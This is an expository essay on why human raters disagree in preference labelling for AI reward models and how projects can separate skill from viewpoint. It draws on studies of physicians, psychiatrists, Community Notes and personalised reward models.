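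Dong and colleagues split a reward model's avoidable error into two parts. The first arises because the model's features make different responses look the same, and the second because no single score can fit the pooled preferences. Richer features reduce the first part but can increase the second, since they expose more of the conflict among those preferences. In tests on simulated preferences, joke ratings, sushi rankings and judgements of chatbot conversations, the total error was often lowest with an intermediate number of features. A model that can leave the extra features unused can always do at least as well with them as without them, so the fitting procedure presumably caused any rise in the total. Even a perfect fit would leave the error that comes from conflicting preferences.

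### How much disagreement comes from values

The 70/30 split is invented, and how much it matters in practice depends on how often raters disagree for such reasons. The 2024 study by Zhang and colleagues is still a useful starting point. Raters preferred different responses in 39% of the comparisons in MultiPref, which had four raters per comparison, and in 24% of those in HelpSteer2, which had three to five. These figures exclude comparisons on which all the raters reported ties or only slight preferences. Besides errors and preferences about length, the causes included formatting (20% of the MultiPref cases and 32% of the HelpSteer2 cases) and taste in creative writing (14% and 22%).

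The disagreements closest to a conflict of values were about refusals. In MultiPref, 16% of disagreements involved whether a request was safe to answer, and 20% involved which of two refusals was better. In HelpSteer2, both figures were zero. How much value conflict appears therefore seems to depend heavily on which prompts a project collects. These shares come from small samples coded by hand. Zhang and colleagues developed the categories on 100 disagreements from each dataset, then had three of the researchers code another 50 from each. The coders agreed only moderately, at about 0.6 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

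Zhang and colleagues also tested whether reward models score responses differently when raters are split. They trained one model on labels combined across raters to predict HelpSteer2's helpfulness scores, which run from 1 to 5. When raters agreed on the better response, the model scored the two responses 1.57 points apart on average. When some raters strongly preferred one response and others strongly preferred the other, the gap was 1.34 points. When most raters called the comparison a tie, it was 0.86. The model therefore scored sharp splits more like agreement than like ties, even though nobody had routed the comparisons to top-rated raters.

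Many datasets make this kind of check impossible. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) points out that major public preference datasets have either one rater or one consensus label per comparison.

A forced choice can also hide agreement. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 20 Malaysians whether responses to value-laden prompts were acceptable, rather than which was best. For example, one person might accept 1957 as the year Malaysia became independent, when the Federation of Malaya gained independence, and another might accept 1963, when Malaya joined with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore to form Malaysia. Three participants judged three responses to each of 107 prompts. On 85 prompts (79%), at least two responses were acceptable to a majority, and picking a single winner would discard all but one of these acceptable responses.

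Chua and colleagues interpret this as evidence of several valid cultural viewpoints, but the 79% figure isn't enough to show that. Participants accepted 65% of the responses they saw. If each participant had accepted each response independently with that probability, about 80% of the prompts would still have had two or more responses accepted by a majority. The study does show that people often find several answers acceptable. A preference label would still record a winner in those cases, making the loser look like a worse answer.

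Some disagreement arises because raters have no settled preference. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) gives an example from PRISM in which one person scored a minimal greeting 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Preserving those scores as three points of view would be wrong. A project has to show some raters the same comparison twice to find out how much disagreement is of this kind.

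### When the raters are physicians

Professional training doesn't remove the problem. The largest recent study is *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* by Borgohain and Mariathas (2026). HealthBench is a dataset for testing AI systems' medical answers, and 186 physicians judged whether the answers met written criteria, such as seeking missing context. They made 60,896 judgements on 29,511 cases and disagreed on 22.5% of the cases, even though 94% had only two judges.

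Other physicians had already marked why some of the prompts were uncertain. Judges disagreed on 28.0% of cases where the prompt lacked context or had ambiguous wording, compared with 13.2% of cases with no marked uncertainty and 13.4% of cases where the only uncertainty was a question medicine has not settled. This suggests that a project planning to escalate disputed medical comparisons may benefit more from supplying the missing context than from hiring another physician. But these categories explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. No physician judged the same case twice, so Borgohain and Mariathas couldn't tell how much of the remaining variation came from considered opinion and how much from inconsistency.

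A single score per physician would probably not explain much either. Differences in how readily physicians said a criterion was met accounted for 2.4% of the variation in their judgements. This measures leniency, so it doesn't rule out large differences in accuracy. Judging within one's own specialty made no detectable difference, but this is a weak test because Borgohain and Mariathas had to infer each physician's specialty from the cases that physician had judged.

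In psychiatry, the disagreements were more systematic. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three certified psychiatrists score 360 AI responses on eight factors, from empathy to potential harm. Although the psychiatrists shared a detailed rubric and had practised together for 90 minutes, only about 27% of the variation in their scores reflected differences between the responses. They disagreed most about responses to psychosis, suicide and self-harm, the cases a project would most want an expert to decide.

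One factor was how clearly a response stated an AI system's limits. The strictest psychiatrist gave high scores only to responses that reminded the user they were talking to an AI and not a professional. The most lenient was satisfied if the response didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. In 163 of the 170 cases where the lenient psychiatrist gave a 4 out of 5, the strict one gave a 2. In interviews, each gave a coherent reason for their standard.

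These figures probably overstate how often the psychiatrists would disagree on preference labels. A psychiatrist who scores every response two points lower than a colleague does would still prefer the same response in every pair. But the psychiatrists differed in more than strictness. The correlation between scores for empathy and scores for setting limits was 0.90 for one psychiatrist and 0.05 for another. These two seem to have understood the factors differently, which could change which response they prefer.

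### A written standard as the reference answer

One good defence of a single skill score is that a developer may ask raters to apply a standard it has written for how its product should behave, rather than asking what they value. Skill then means applying the standard correctly, and a rater who would personally answer the pet question can still follow a rule that says to decline. The developer is responsible for the rule, and people who dislike it can criticise the developer.

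This works only if the reference answers come from the standard. Suppose the developer's rule is to answer the pet question, but the raters still follow their own values. B raters are now right 90% of the time and A raters 10%, and a large panel's majority is always wrong. A developer who wrote a standard but still scored raters against the majority would promote raters who ignore the standard.

Some disagreements disappear once someone writes a rule. *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* (2026) gives the example of labelling "Berlin" in a sentence that begins "Berlin decided". A rater could label it as a place or an organisation, and one line in the guidelines would settle which. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026), which draws on interviews and earlier research, recommends better instructions even when a label depends on a rater's values or beliefs.

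Experts can help write the standard instead of labelling each response. For *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026), psychologists and psychiatrists helped write criteria for judging responses to people with symptoms of psychosis. The raters who applied the criteria reached substantial agreement, and the paper leaves using domain experts as raters to future work. The agreement shows that the raters could apply the criteria consistently, which is what the defence requires, but not that other clinicians would choose the same criteria.

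How well this works depends on what people have to judge under the standard. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), a study of emotional support from AI, two experts agreed well on how far a response soothed the user (0.80) and less well on how far it endorsed what the user had said (0.40). The second estimate is imprecise (95% interval 0.04 to 0.64).

The defence is weakest where the standard doesn't cover a case or its principles conflict. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) distinguishes three situations. If all the principles favour the same response, the rater has nothing to decide. If they conflict, the rater has to choose which matters more. If none favours either response, the rater can choose freely. According to *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026), which discusses that work, a large share of alignment data involves principles that conflict or favour neither response. Annotators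 sometimes disagreed even when all the principles favoured the same response. A skill score can fairly count those cases as errors, since the right answer is clear from the standard.

Even a detailed standard leaves room for interpretation. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025), three models judged whether 5,000 responses complied with OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company's models should behave. Claude 4 Sonnet found problems in 48.1% of the responses, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 36.5% and o3 in 35.5%. Their agreement was moderate, at 0.42, and the researchers concluded that most disagreements came from different interpretations rather than oversights. In one case about loan decisions, o3 found a violation because the response lacked a disclaimer about financial advice, although the response's purpose was educational. The strict psychiatrist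 wanted a similar disclaimer. The study was a stress test, so ordinary responses would probably cause less disagreement.

Even small gaps in a standard can be enough to sort raters by their values. Suppose the standard settles nine comparisons in ten, and everyone applies it correctly 90% of the time. On the remaining tenth, raters follow their own values and the project scores them against a large panel's majority. A raters then match the reference answer 90% of the time overall, and B raters

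0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%.

After each rater has given 200 labels, a random A rater will outrank a random B rater more than 99% of the time. If the project sends the unsettled comparisons to its top-rated raters, the A response will again get about 90% of the labels. If it leaves those comparisons out of the scores, both groups score 90%, and the top-rated raters are again about 70% A and 30% B.

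That corrects the ratings, but someone still has to decide the unsettled comparisons. If the project routes them by skill, it leaves the decision to people who have shown only that they can apply the existing rules. If it writes known answers for these comparisons, whoever writes the answers makes the decision, and "skill" on them means agreeing with that person. Professional expertise settles only part of the question. A psychiatrist can judge whether a reminder that the user is talking to an AI is likely to make someone close the chat, but it is up to the developer whether the product should give the reminder anyway. Once that rule exists, the strict and lenient psychiatrists could both apply it.

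*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) adapts two procedures that American law uses for such gaps. One gives models instructions for interpreting rules, based on the principles judges use to read statutes. The other rewrites ambiguous rules until they produce more consistent judgements, much as a government agency issues detailed regulations under a general law. Both showed initial promise in reducing ambiguity. A labelling project could apply the second by sending unsettled comparisons to the people who maintain the standard, so that they can amend it before anyone scores a rater on those cases.

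## Separating skill from viewpoint

In the 70/30 example, a conflict of values gave response A 66% of the labels. A near tie could produce the same split, as could a persuasive mistake in A that fools 70% of the raters. The table compares the three causes, assuming that raters with a settled opinion follow it 90% of the time.

| Cause of the split | A rater repeats their own label | Two random raters agree | Share choosing A after seeing the relevant evidence |
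|---|---|---|---|
| Near tie | 55% | 55% | 66% |
| Conflict of values | 82% | 55% | 66% |
| Persuasive mistake in A | 82% | 55% | 10% |

Repeated labels can identify a near tie, and about 25 repeats are usually enough to tell 82% from 55%. They can't distinguish a conflict of values from a persuasive mistake until the raters see evidence.

### Asking the same rater again

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study from October, had 87 people compare responses to questions they had once asked ChatGPT. Only one response in each pair drew on personal details about them. Three days later, ten participants judged a total of 75 pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response in 51 of the 75 (68%). They repeated 74% of the choices they had first rated "much better" and 59% of those rated "slightly better", but with so few pairs the difference could be chance.

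The participants had asked the questions themselves, so uncertainty about what the user wanted probably doesn't explain why their answers changed. If each person had a fixed favourite and chose it with the same probability on both days, 68% agreement would mean choosing it 80% of the time, since 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. Agreement might have been higher if participants had been forced to choose one response, because moving to "about the same" on the second day also counted as a change.

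A high repeat rate doesn't show that a rater is right. Someone who believes that the Sieve of Eratosthenes finds generators will choose the wrong response both times. Raters may also remember their first answer, which makes them look more settled than they are.

Swapping the order of the responses catches a different fault. Lars, the rater who always picks the response shown first, would look consistent if the order stayed the same, but he would switch responses every time it was reversed. A single switch could also be ordinary wavering, so a project needs several reversed pairs to see whether a rater keeps favouring one position. The test can't detect a mistake about the content.

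A project can also test a rater's consistency by rewording a prompt. *Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) compared each person's harm ratings for pairs of prompts that asked for the same thing in different words. The two ratings differed by more than 30 points out of 100 in 16.7% of cases. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version. But the test used only three such pairs, and it depends on the researchers' judgement that both versions mean the same thing.

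These checks don't show when two raters have understood the question differently. If one always takes "helpful" to mean informative and another always takes it to mean emotionally supportive, both can be consistent. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest interviewing raters about how they interpret the criteria.

Raters' consistency is also related to their viewpoint. In the same harm ratings, the more consistent half of the raters scored prompts 13 points more harmful on average, and dropping the inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistent judgements tend to be more permissive. Part of the link may come from the scale, because someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to vary. Whatever the cause, keeping only the consistent raters would have made these labels stricter.

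### Splitting the variance

In their proposal, which dates from April 2026, Ghafouri and colleagues divide the variation in labels into an artefact part and a preference part:

total variance = artefact variance + preference variance.

They would estimate the artefact part from raters' inconsistencies, and the preference part from differences between raters who are each consistent. Suppose a label is 1 when a rater chooses response A and 0 when they choose response B, and p is one rater's chance of choosing A. The artefact part is then the average of p × (1 − p) across raters, and the preference part is the variance of p between raters.

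In the 70/30 example, p is 0.9 for 70% of the raters and 0.1 for the rest. The total variance is 0.224, of which 0.09 is artefact and 0.134 is preference, so about 60% of it comes from stable differences between raters. If every rater had a 66% chance of choosing A, all of the variance would be artefact. A project can estimate the artefact part without knowing p, because it equals half the rate at which raters change their label when they repeat a comparison.

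"Preference" is a misleading name for the other part, because stable disagreement can also be about facts. The calculation separates stable disagreement from unstable labels, but it gives the same numbers whether 70% of the raters have different tastes from the rest or have fallen for a persuasive mistake.

### Comparing groups and showing evidence

Knowing which raters hold which values makes it possible to compare agreement within and between groups. In the 70/30 example, two raters from the same group agree 82% of the time, and two from different groups agree 18% of the time. A large gap shows that something divides the groups, but the cause could be a misconception that members of one group learned from the same textbook.

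A project can also easily choose the wrong groups. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, tested whether six characteristics, including age, education and political orientation, explained how people on PRISM used a scale from 0 to 100. Only the link between gender and how high people's scores were overall survived a correction for multiple tests, and it explained 1.8% of the variation. Grouping raters by how they labelled other comparisons may work better, as long as the project checks agreement on comparisons that it didn't use to form the groups.

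To test whether raters disagree because of a factual mistake, a project can show them a source or a worked solution and ask them to label the comparison again. Another group should relabel it without the evidence, to show how often raters change their labels anyway. If the disagreement disappears only in the group that saw the evidence, it was probably about facts.

The closest large experiment is in *Birdwatch* (Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues, 2022), which studied short notes that Twitter users wrote to correct misleading posts. It surveyed 15,935 users, showing some of them posts with notes and others the same posts without. The notes made people about 26% less likely to agree with a post's main claim, and the effect did not differ significantly between Democrats and Republicans. This does not show that the notes brought the two groups closer together, because the gap between them stays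 the same if both move by the same amount.

The wording of the follow-up question also mattered. Wojcik and colleagues found that people who saw a note agreed less with the claim, but their ratings of the post's accuracy did not change significantly. The researchers speculate that some readers accepted the correction and still felt the post expressed a larger truth. A labelling project should therefore ask about the specific error as well as the overall preference. Raters who still disagree may have different values, but they may also distrust the source.

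### Adding a viewpoint to the model

Liu and colleagues, in their survey for statisticians, point out the limits of describing each rater with one reliability number that stays the same in every context. A model can instead give each rater a position and let it affect different comparisons differently. The largest system of this kind is Community Notes, the successor to Birdwatch on X (formerly Twitter). Users write notes on posts and rate one another's notes, and X shows a note publicly only if people who usually disagree both find it helpful. The core model predicts rater u's rating of note n as

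rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n.

A rating is 1 for helpful, 0.5 for somewhat helpful and 0 for not helpful. The constant μ reflects how readily people call notes helpful in general, i_u is the rater's leniency, and i_n is the note's helpfulness after accounting for the other terms. The factors f_u and f_n place the rater and the note on a line. Their product raises the prediction when both are on the same side of zero and lowers it when they are on opposite sides. The algorithm infers these positions from who rates notes alike, without any labels for who is on the left or the right.

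The fit minimises the squared errors plus a penalty, which is 0.15 times the square of each intercept (μ, i_u and i_n) and 0.03 times the square of each factor. Because the penalty is heavier on intercepts, the fit explains ratings by viewpoint where it can. A note gets a high i_n only if raters with different viewpoints like it. X shows notes with an i_n of at least 0.40. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026) gives the same penalties and threshold for the core model, although X has since added other models and checks.

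In this invented example, the same 20 people rate two notes. Eighteen of them have a factor of +1 and two have −1. To keep the arithmetic short, μ is fixed at 0.4 and every i_u at zero.

| | Helpful votes from the 18 | Helpful votes from the 2 | f_n | i_n | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liked by one side | 18 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.10 | Hidden |
| Liked by both sides | 16 | 2 | −0.05 | 0.53 | Shown |

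Both notes have 18 helpful votes out of 20, so a majority vote would treat them alike. The model predicts 0.4 + 0.1 + 0.5 = 1 for the larger side's ratings of the one-sided note and 0.4 + 0.1 − 0.5 = 0 for the smaller side's. Viewpoint explains nearly all of them, which leaves little for i_n. But the other note's i_n depends heavily on the two people in the minority. If one changes their vote to "not helpful", i_n falls to 0.29 and X hides the note.

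*Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (2025) applies the formula to agreement with statements, to find ones that both Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders support. For preference labels, a comparison replaces the note and "chose A" replaces "helpful". In the 70/30 example, with μ at 0.5 and the two groups at +1 and −1, the comparison gets an intercept of 0 and a factor of 0.4. The formula then predicts a 90% chance of choosing A for the group at +1 and 10% for the group at −1, and neither group loses skill points. A large factor means the comparison may be contested.

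### Measuring skill around a viewpoint

The formula has a term for leniency but none for skill. In the 2022 version, Wojcik and colleagues dealt with poor raters by fitting the model once, removing everyone who matched fewer than 66% of its provisional verdicts, and fitting it again. This also scores people against a consensus, but one that already requires support from both sides.

Scoring people this way may also change how they vote. In September 2022, the platform made the right to write notes depend on raters' agreement with its verdicts. *Auditing the Auditors* (Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared the periods before and after this change. The share of raters on the minority side fell from 41.6% to 36.2%. Among 1,202 people active in both periods, the correlation between their ratings and their alignment with the notes fell from 0.79 to 0.53. Both declines are consistent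 with people starting to vote for the expected winner, but the platform also relaxed its definition of "helpful" at about the same time, so the rule may not explain the whole change.

Alimohammadi and colleagues propose measuring how predictable each rater is after the model accounts for viewpoint. For each rater, they average the squared differences between actual and predicted ratings, then weight the rater by 1 divided by that average. A rater whose ratings typically differ from the predictions by 0.2 gets four times the weight of one whose ratings differ by 0.4. A rater with a minority viewpoint therefore keeps their influence if their ratings are consistent. In tests on ratings one week ahead, the method reduced mean error by 5.7% and median error by 28%.

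However, a rater can be very predictable without being skilled, for example by approving every note from their own side and rejecting the rest. The test measured how well the model forecasts ratings, not whether the ratings were correct. A labelling project could use this method to find careless raters, but it would need comparisons with known answers to find good ones.

### How well Community Notes works

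Wojcik and colleagues, who worked at Twitter, compared their algorithm with a simpler rule that chose notes with at least 84% helpful votes. In a survey of 7,387 users, the simpler rule's notes made people 22% less likely to agree with a misleading post, and the algorithm's notes made them 41% less likely. They had used this survey to pick the best of several algorithms, so some of the advantage was probably due to chance. The later survey, which gave the 26% figure, is a fairer test, although it also included notes that scored too low for Twitter to show. In randomised tests on the live platform, people who saw a note on a post were 25% to 34% less likely to like or repost it.

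The assumption that viewpoints lie on a single line has held up less well. In *Two Fault Lines*, Andreou and Sirivianos (2026) refitted the core model to 212.9 million ratings by 1.07 million people. On a slightly later dataset, adding a second line reduced the error on held-out ratings by 6%, and adding a third reduced it by only another 0.3%. They interpret the first line as left against right and the second as trust in institutions.

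To check that the second line reflected people and not just topics, they estimated raters' positions without any notes about COVID or Ukraine. Those positions still helped predict how the same raters rated notes on both subjects. This is better evidence of a stable viewpoint than agreement on the comparisons used to find it, though it doesn't show that the viewpoint is trust in institutions.

Among notes that had at least 100 ratings and hardly divided left from right, X published 71.5% of those that divided people least on the second line and 11.7% of those that divided them most. But Andreou and Sirivianos found that these divisive notes had low intercepts even in the two-line model, so adding a second line would not be enough to get them published under the current rule.

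A labelling project would have far less data. Andreou and Sirivianos kept only people who had given at least 10 ratings and notes that had received at least 5, whereas many comparisons get three labels or fewer. With so little data, the penalties pull most positions towards zero, and a contested comparison may look like a near tie.

### Why agreement is not truth

Agreement across viewpoints rules out the explanation that only one side likes the answer, but both sides can still make the same mistake. If 60% of each group chooses a fluent but wrong response, the comparison gets a factor near zero and an intercept that favours the wrong response. Conversely, a true correction gets a low intercept if one side rejects it.

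The result can also change while the facts stay the same. Columbia Journalism Review's *As Tech Companies Further Embrace Community Notes* describes a note that corrected an unsupported claim and reached "helpful" status in about three hours. The account that had posted the claim then asked its more than 160,000 Telegram followers to vote against the note, which lost its status after about a day. The timing doesn't prove that the campaign caused the change, but the claim was still unsupported.

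### Models that keep raters apart

Community Notes uses viewpoints to find one answer that suits everyone. Other methods predict each person's answer and leave the choice of whom to follow until later. *Jury Learning* (Gordon and colleagues, 2022), an early statement of this idea, trains a model to predict how each annotator would label an item. The developer then specifies which kinds of people should sit on a jury and in what proportions, and the model combines the jurors' predicted labels.

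The choice of jury can decide the outcome. In the 70/30 example, a jury with the same mixture as the raters would cast 66% of its votes for declining, on average. An evenly split jury would cast 50%, and a jury with the proportions reversed would cast 34%. Jury learning doesn't determine which jury is right, but it requires someone to choose one openly.

Predicting individuals is difficult when each person has given few labels. Raj's PEBS, from June 2026, deals with this by shrinkage, which pulls uncertain estimates towards the average. It starts with a reward model trained on everyone's preferences and converts its score into each rater's own scale:

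rater's score = slope × reward + offset.

The method first fits a slope and an offset to each rater's data. It then mixes each of them with the population average, giving the rater's own estimate the weight

variance between raters / (variance between raters + sampling variance of this rater's estimate).

Shrinkage gives a rater's own estimate less weight when it is noisier. If the variance between raters is 4, an estimate with a sampling variance of 12 gets a weight of 0.25, and one with a sampling variance of 1 gets 0.8. On scores from 1,394 PRISM raters, the typical error was 25.5 points when all raters shared one slope and offset, 23.7 when each rater had their own, and 23.3 when shrinkage was added, a total reduction of 8.6%. On a dataset of harm ratings, the reduction was 9.7%.

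But PEBS left the accuracy of predicted choices unchanged at 68.3%. Raj explains that this has to happen whenever the slope is positive, because changing a rater's scale doesn't change which response scores higher. PEBS can represent a harsh rater and a generous one, but not two people who prefer different responses to the pet question. To represent that disagreement, a project would have to shrink its estimates of each rater's viewpoint, not just of their scale.

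*PrefMoE* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, May 2026) trains four reward sub-models on people's preferences between clips of simulated robots moving. A router weights each sub-model's score according to the clip. On six movement tasks labelled by 100 annotators, robots trained with this reward averaged 84.3 points, compared with 77.4 for the same design with a single sub-model. On five tasks with labels from only 10 annotators, the averages were 74.6% with four sub-models and 73.4% with one, a difference within the variation between runs.

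Yuan and colleagues also varied the number of annotators while keeping the number of labelled pairs fixed. The extra sub-models made almost no difference with 10 annotators but a substantial difference with 100, which suggests that they help with conflicting labels. PrefMoE can apply different criteria in different situations, but its router receives only the clip, not who labelled it, and the model outputs one score per clip. It therefore can't predict that two people will disagree about the same pair or reproduce the cycle of votes described earlier.

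A mixture model that tracks each rater separately would give each person a probability of belonging to each type. In the 70/30 example, a new rater has a 70% chance of belonging to the group that prefers declining. One label for declining multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.1, or 9, and raises that chance to 95%. For this to work, the project has to record who gave each label and already know the two types. Finding the types can be hard. Dumoulin and colleagues, for example, failed to separate the sentence-length preferences of two simulated raters.

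### Routing a contested comparison

The cost rule doesn't work for a contested comparison, because there is no correct label that an expert is more likely to choose. A project can sample raters from each viewpoint instead. In the 70/30 example, five raters chosen at random would have a 17% chance of including nobody from the smaller group. Choosing five from each group avoids this, and the project can still recover the overall figure by weighting the groups' results by 0.7 and 0.3. Within each group, the project can still select for skill by preferring raters who do well on comparisons with known answers.

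It should then store the distribution of labels as well as the winner. Majority voting can under-represent some groups, and Chua and colleagues cite work that treats how labels are combined as a choice about values. The overall figure of 66% isn't enough, because a near tie could produce the same figure. Storing 90% and 10% for the two groups preserves the difference, which a product could use if it can behave differently for different users.

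If the product has to behave the same way for everyone, whoever sets its standard should make the decision. When helpfulness conflicts with safety, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends guidelines for the specific policy and separate labels for individual rules. Once a rule covers the comparison, the project can route by skill again.

Suppose a user has $5,000 to spare and a student loan at 6% interest, and asks what to do with the money. Response A recommends repaying the loan, while Response B recommends buying shares and calculates the expected gain. Two thirds of the raters choose A. The right way to handle their disagreement depends on the test results.

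| What the tests find | Likely cause | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Raters match their own earlier labels no more often than they match one another | Near tie | Record a tie and don't pay for an expert |
| Raters repeat their choices, but those who chose B switch when they see a corrected calculation | Knowledge gap | Send it to someone who can check the calculation, if the cost rule justifies it |
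| Raters keep their choices after seeing the correct calculation, and those who chose B also prefer riskier advice in other comparisons | Conflict of values | Keep the labels by group and ask whoever sets the standard how much risk the assistant should suggest |

Raters can disagree about a comparison for more than one reason. If B's calculation is wrong, some raters who preferred B may switch when they see the correction, while others still think the risk is worth taking. The project should have the calculation checked before asking anyone to decide about risk, because otherwise some disagreement caused by the error will look like a conflict of values.
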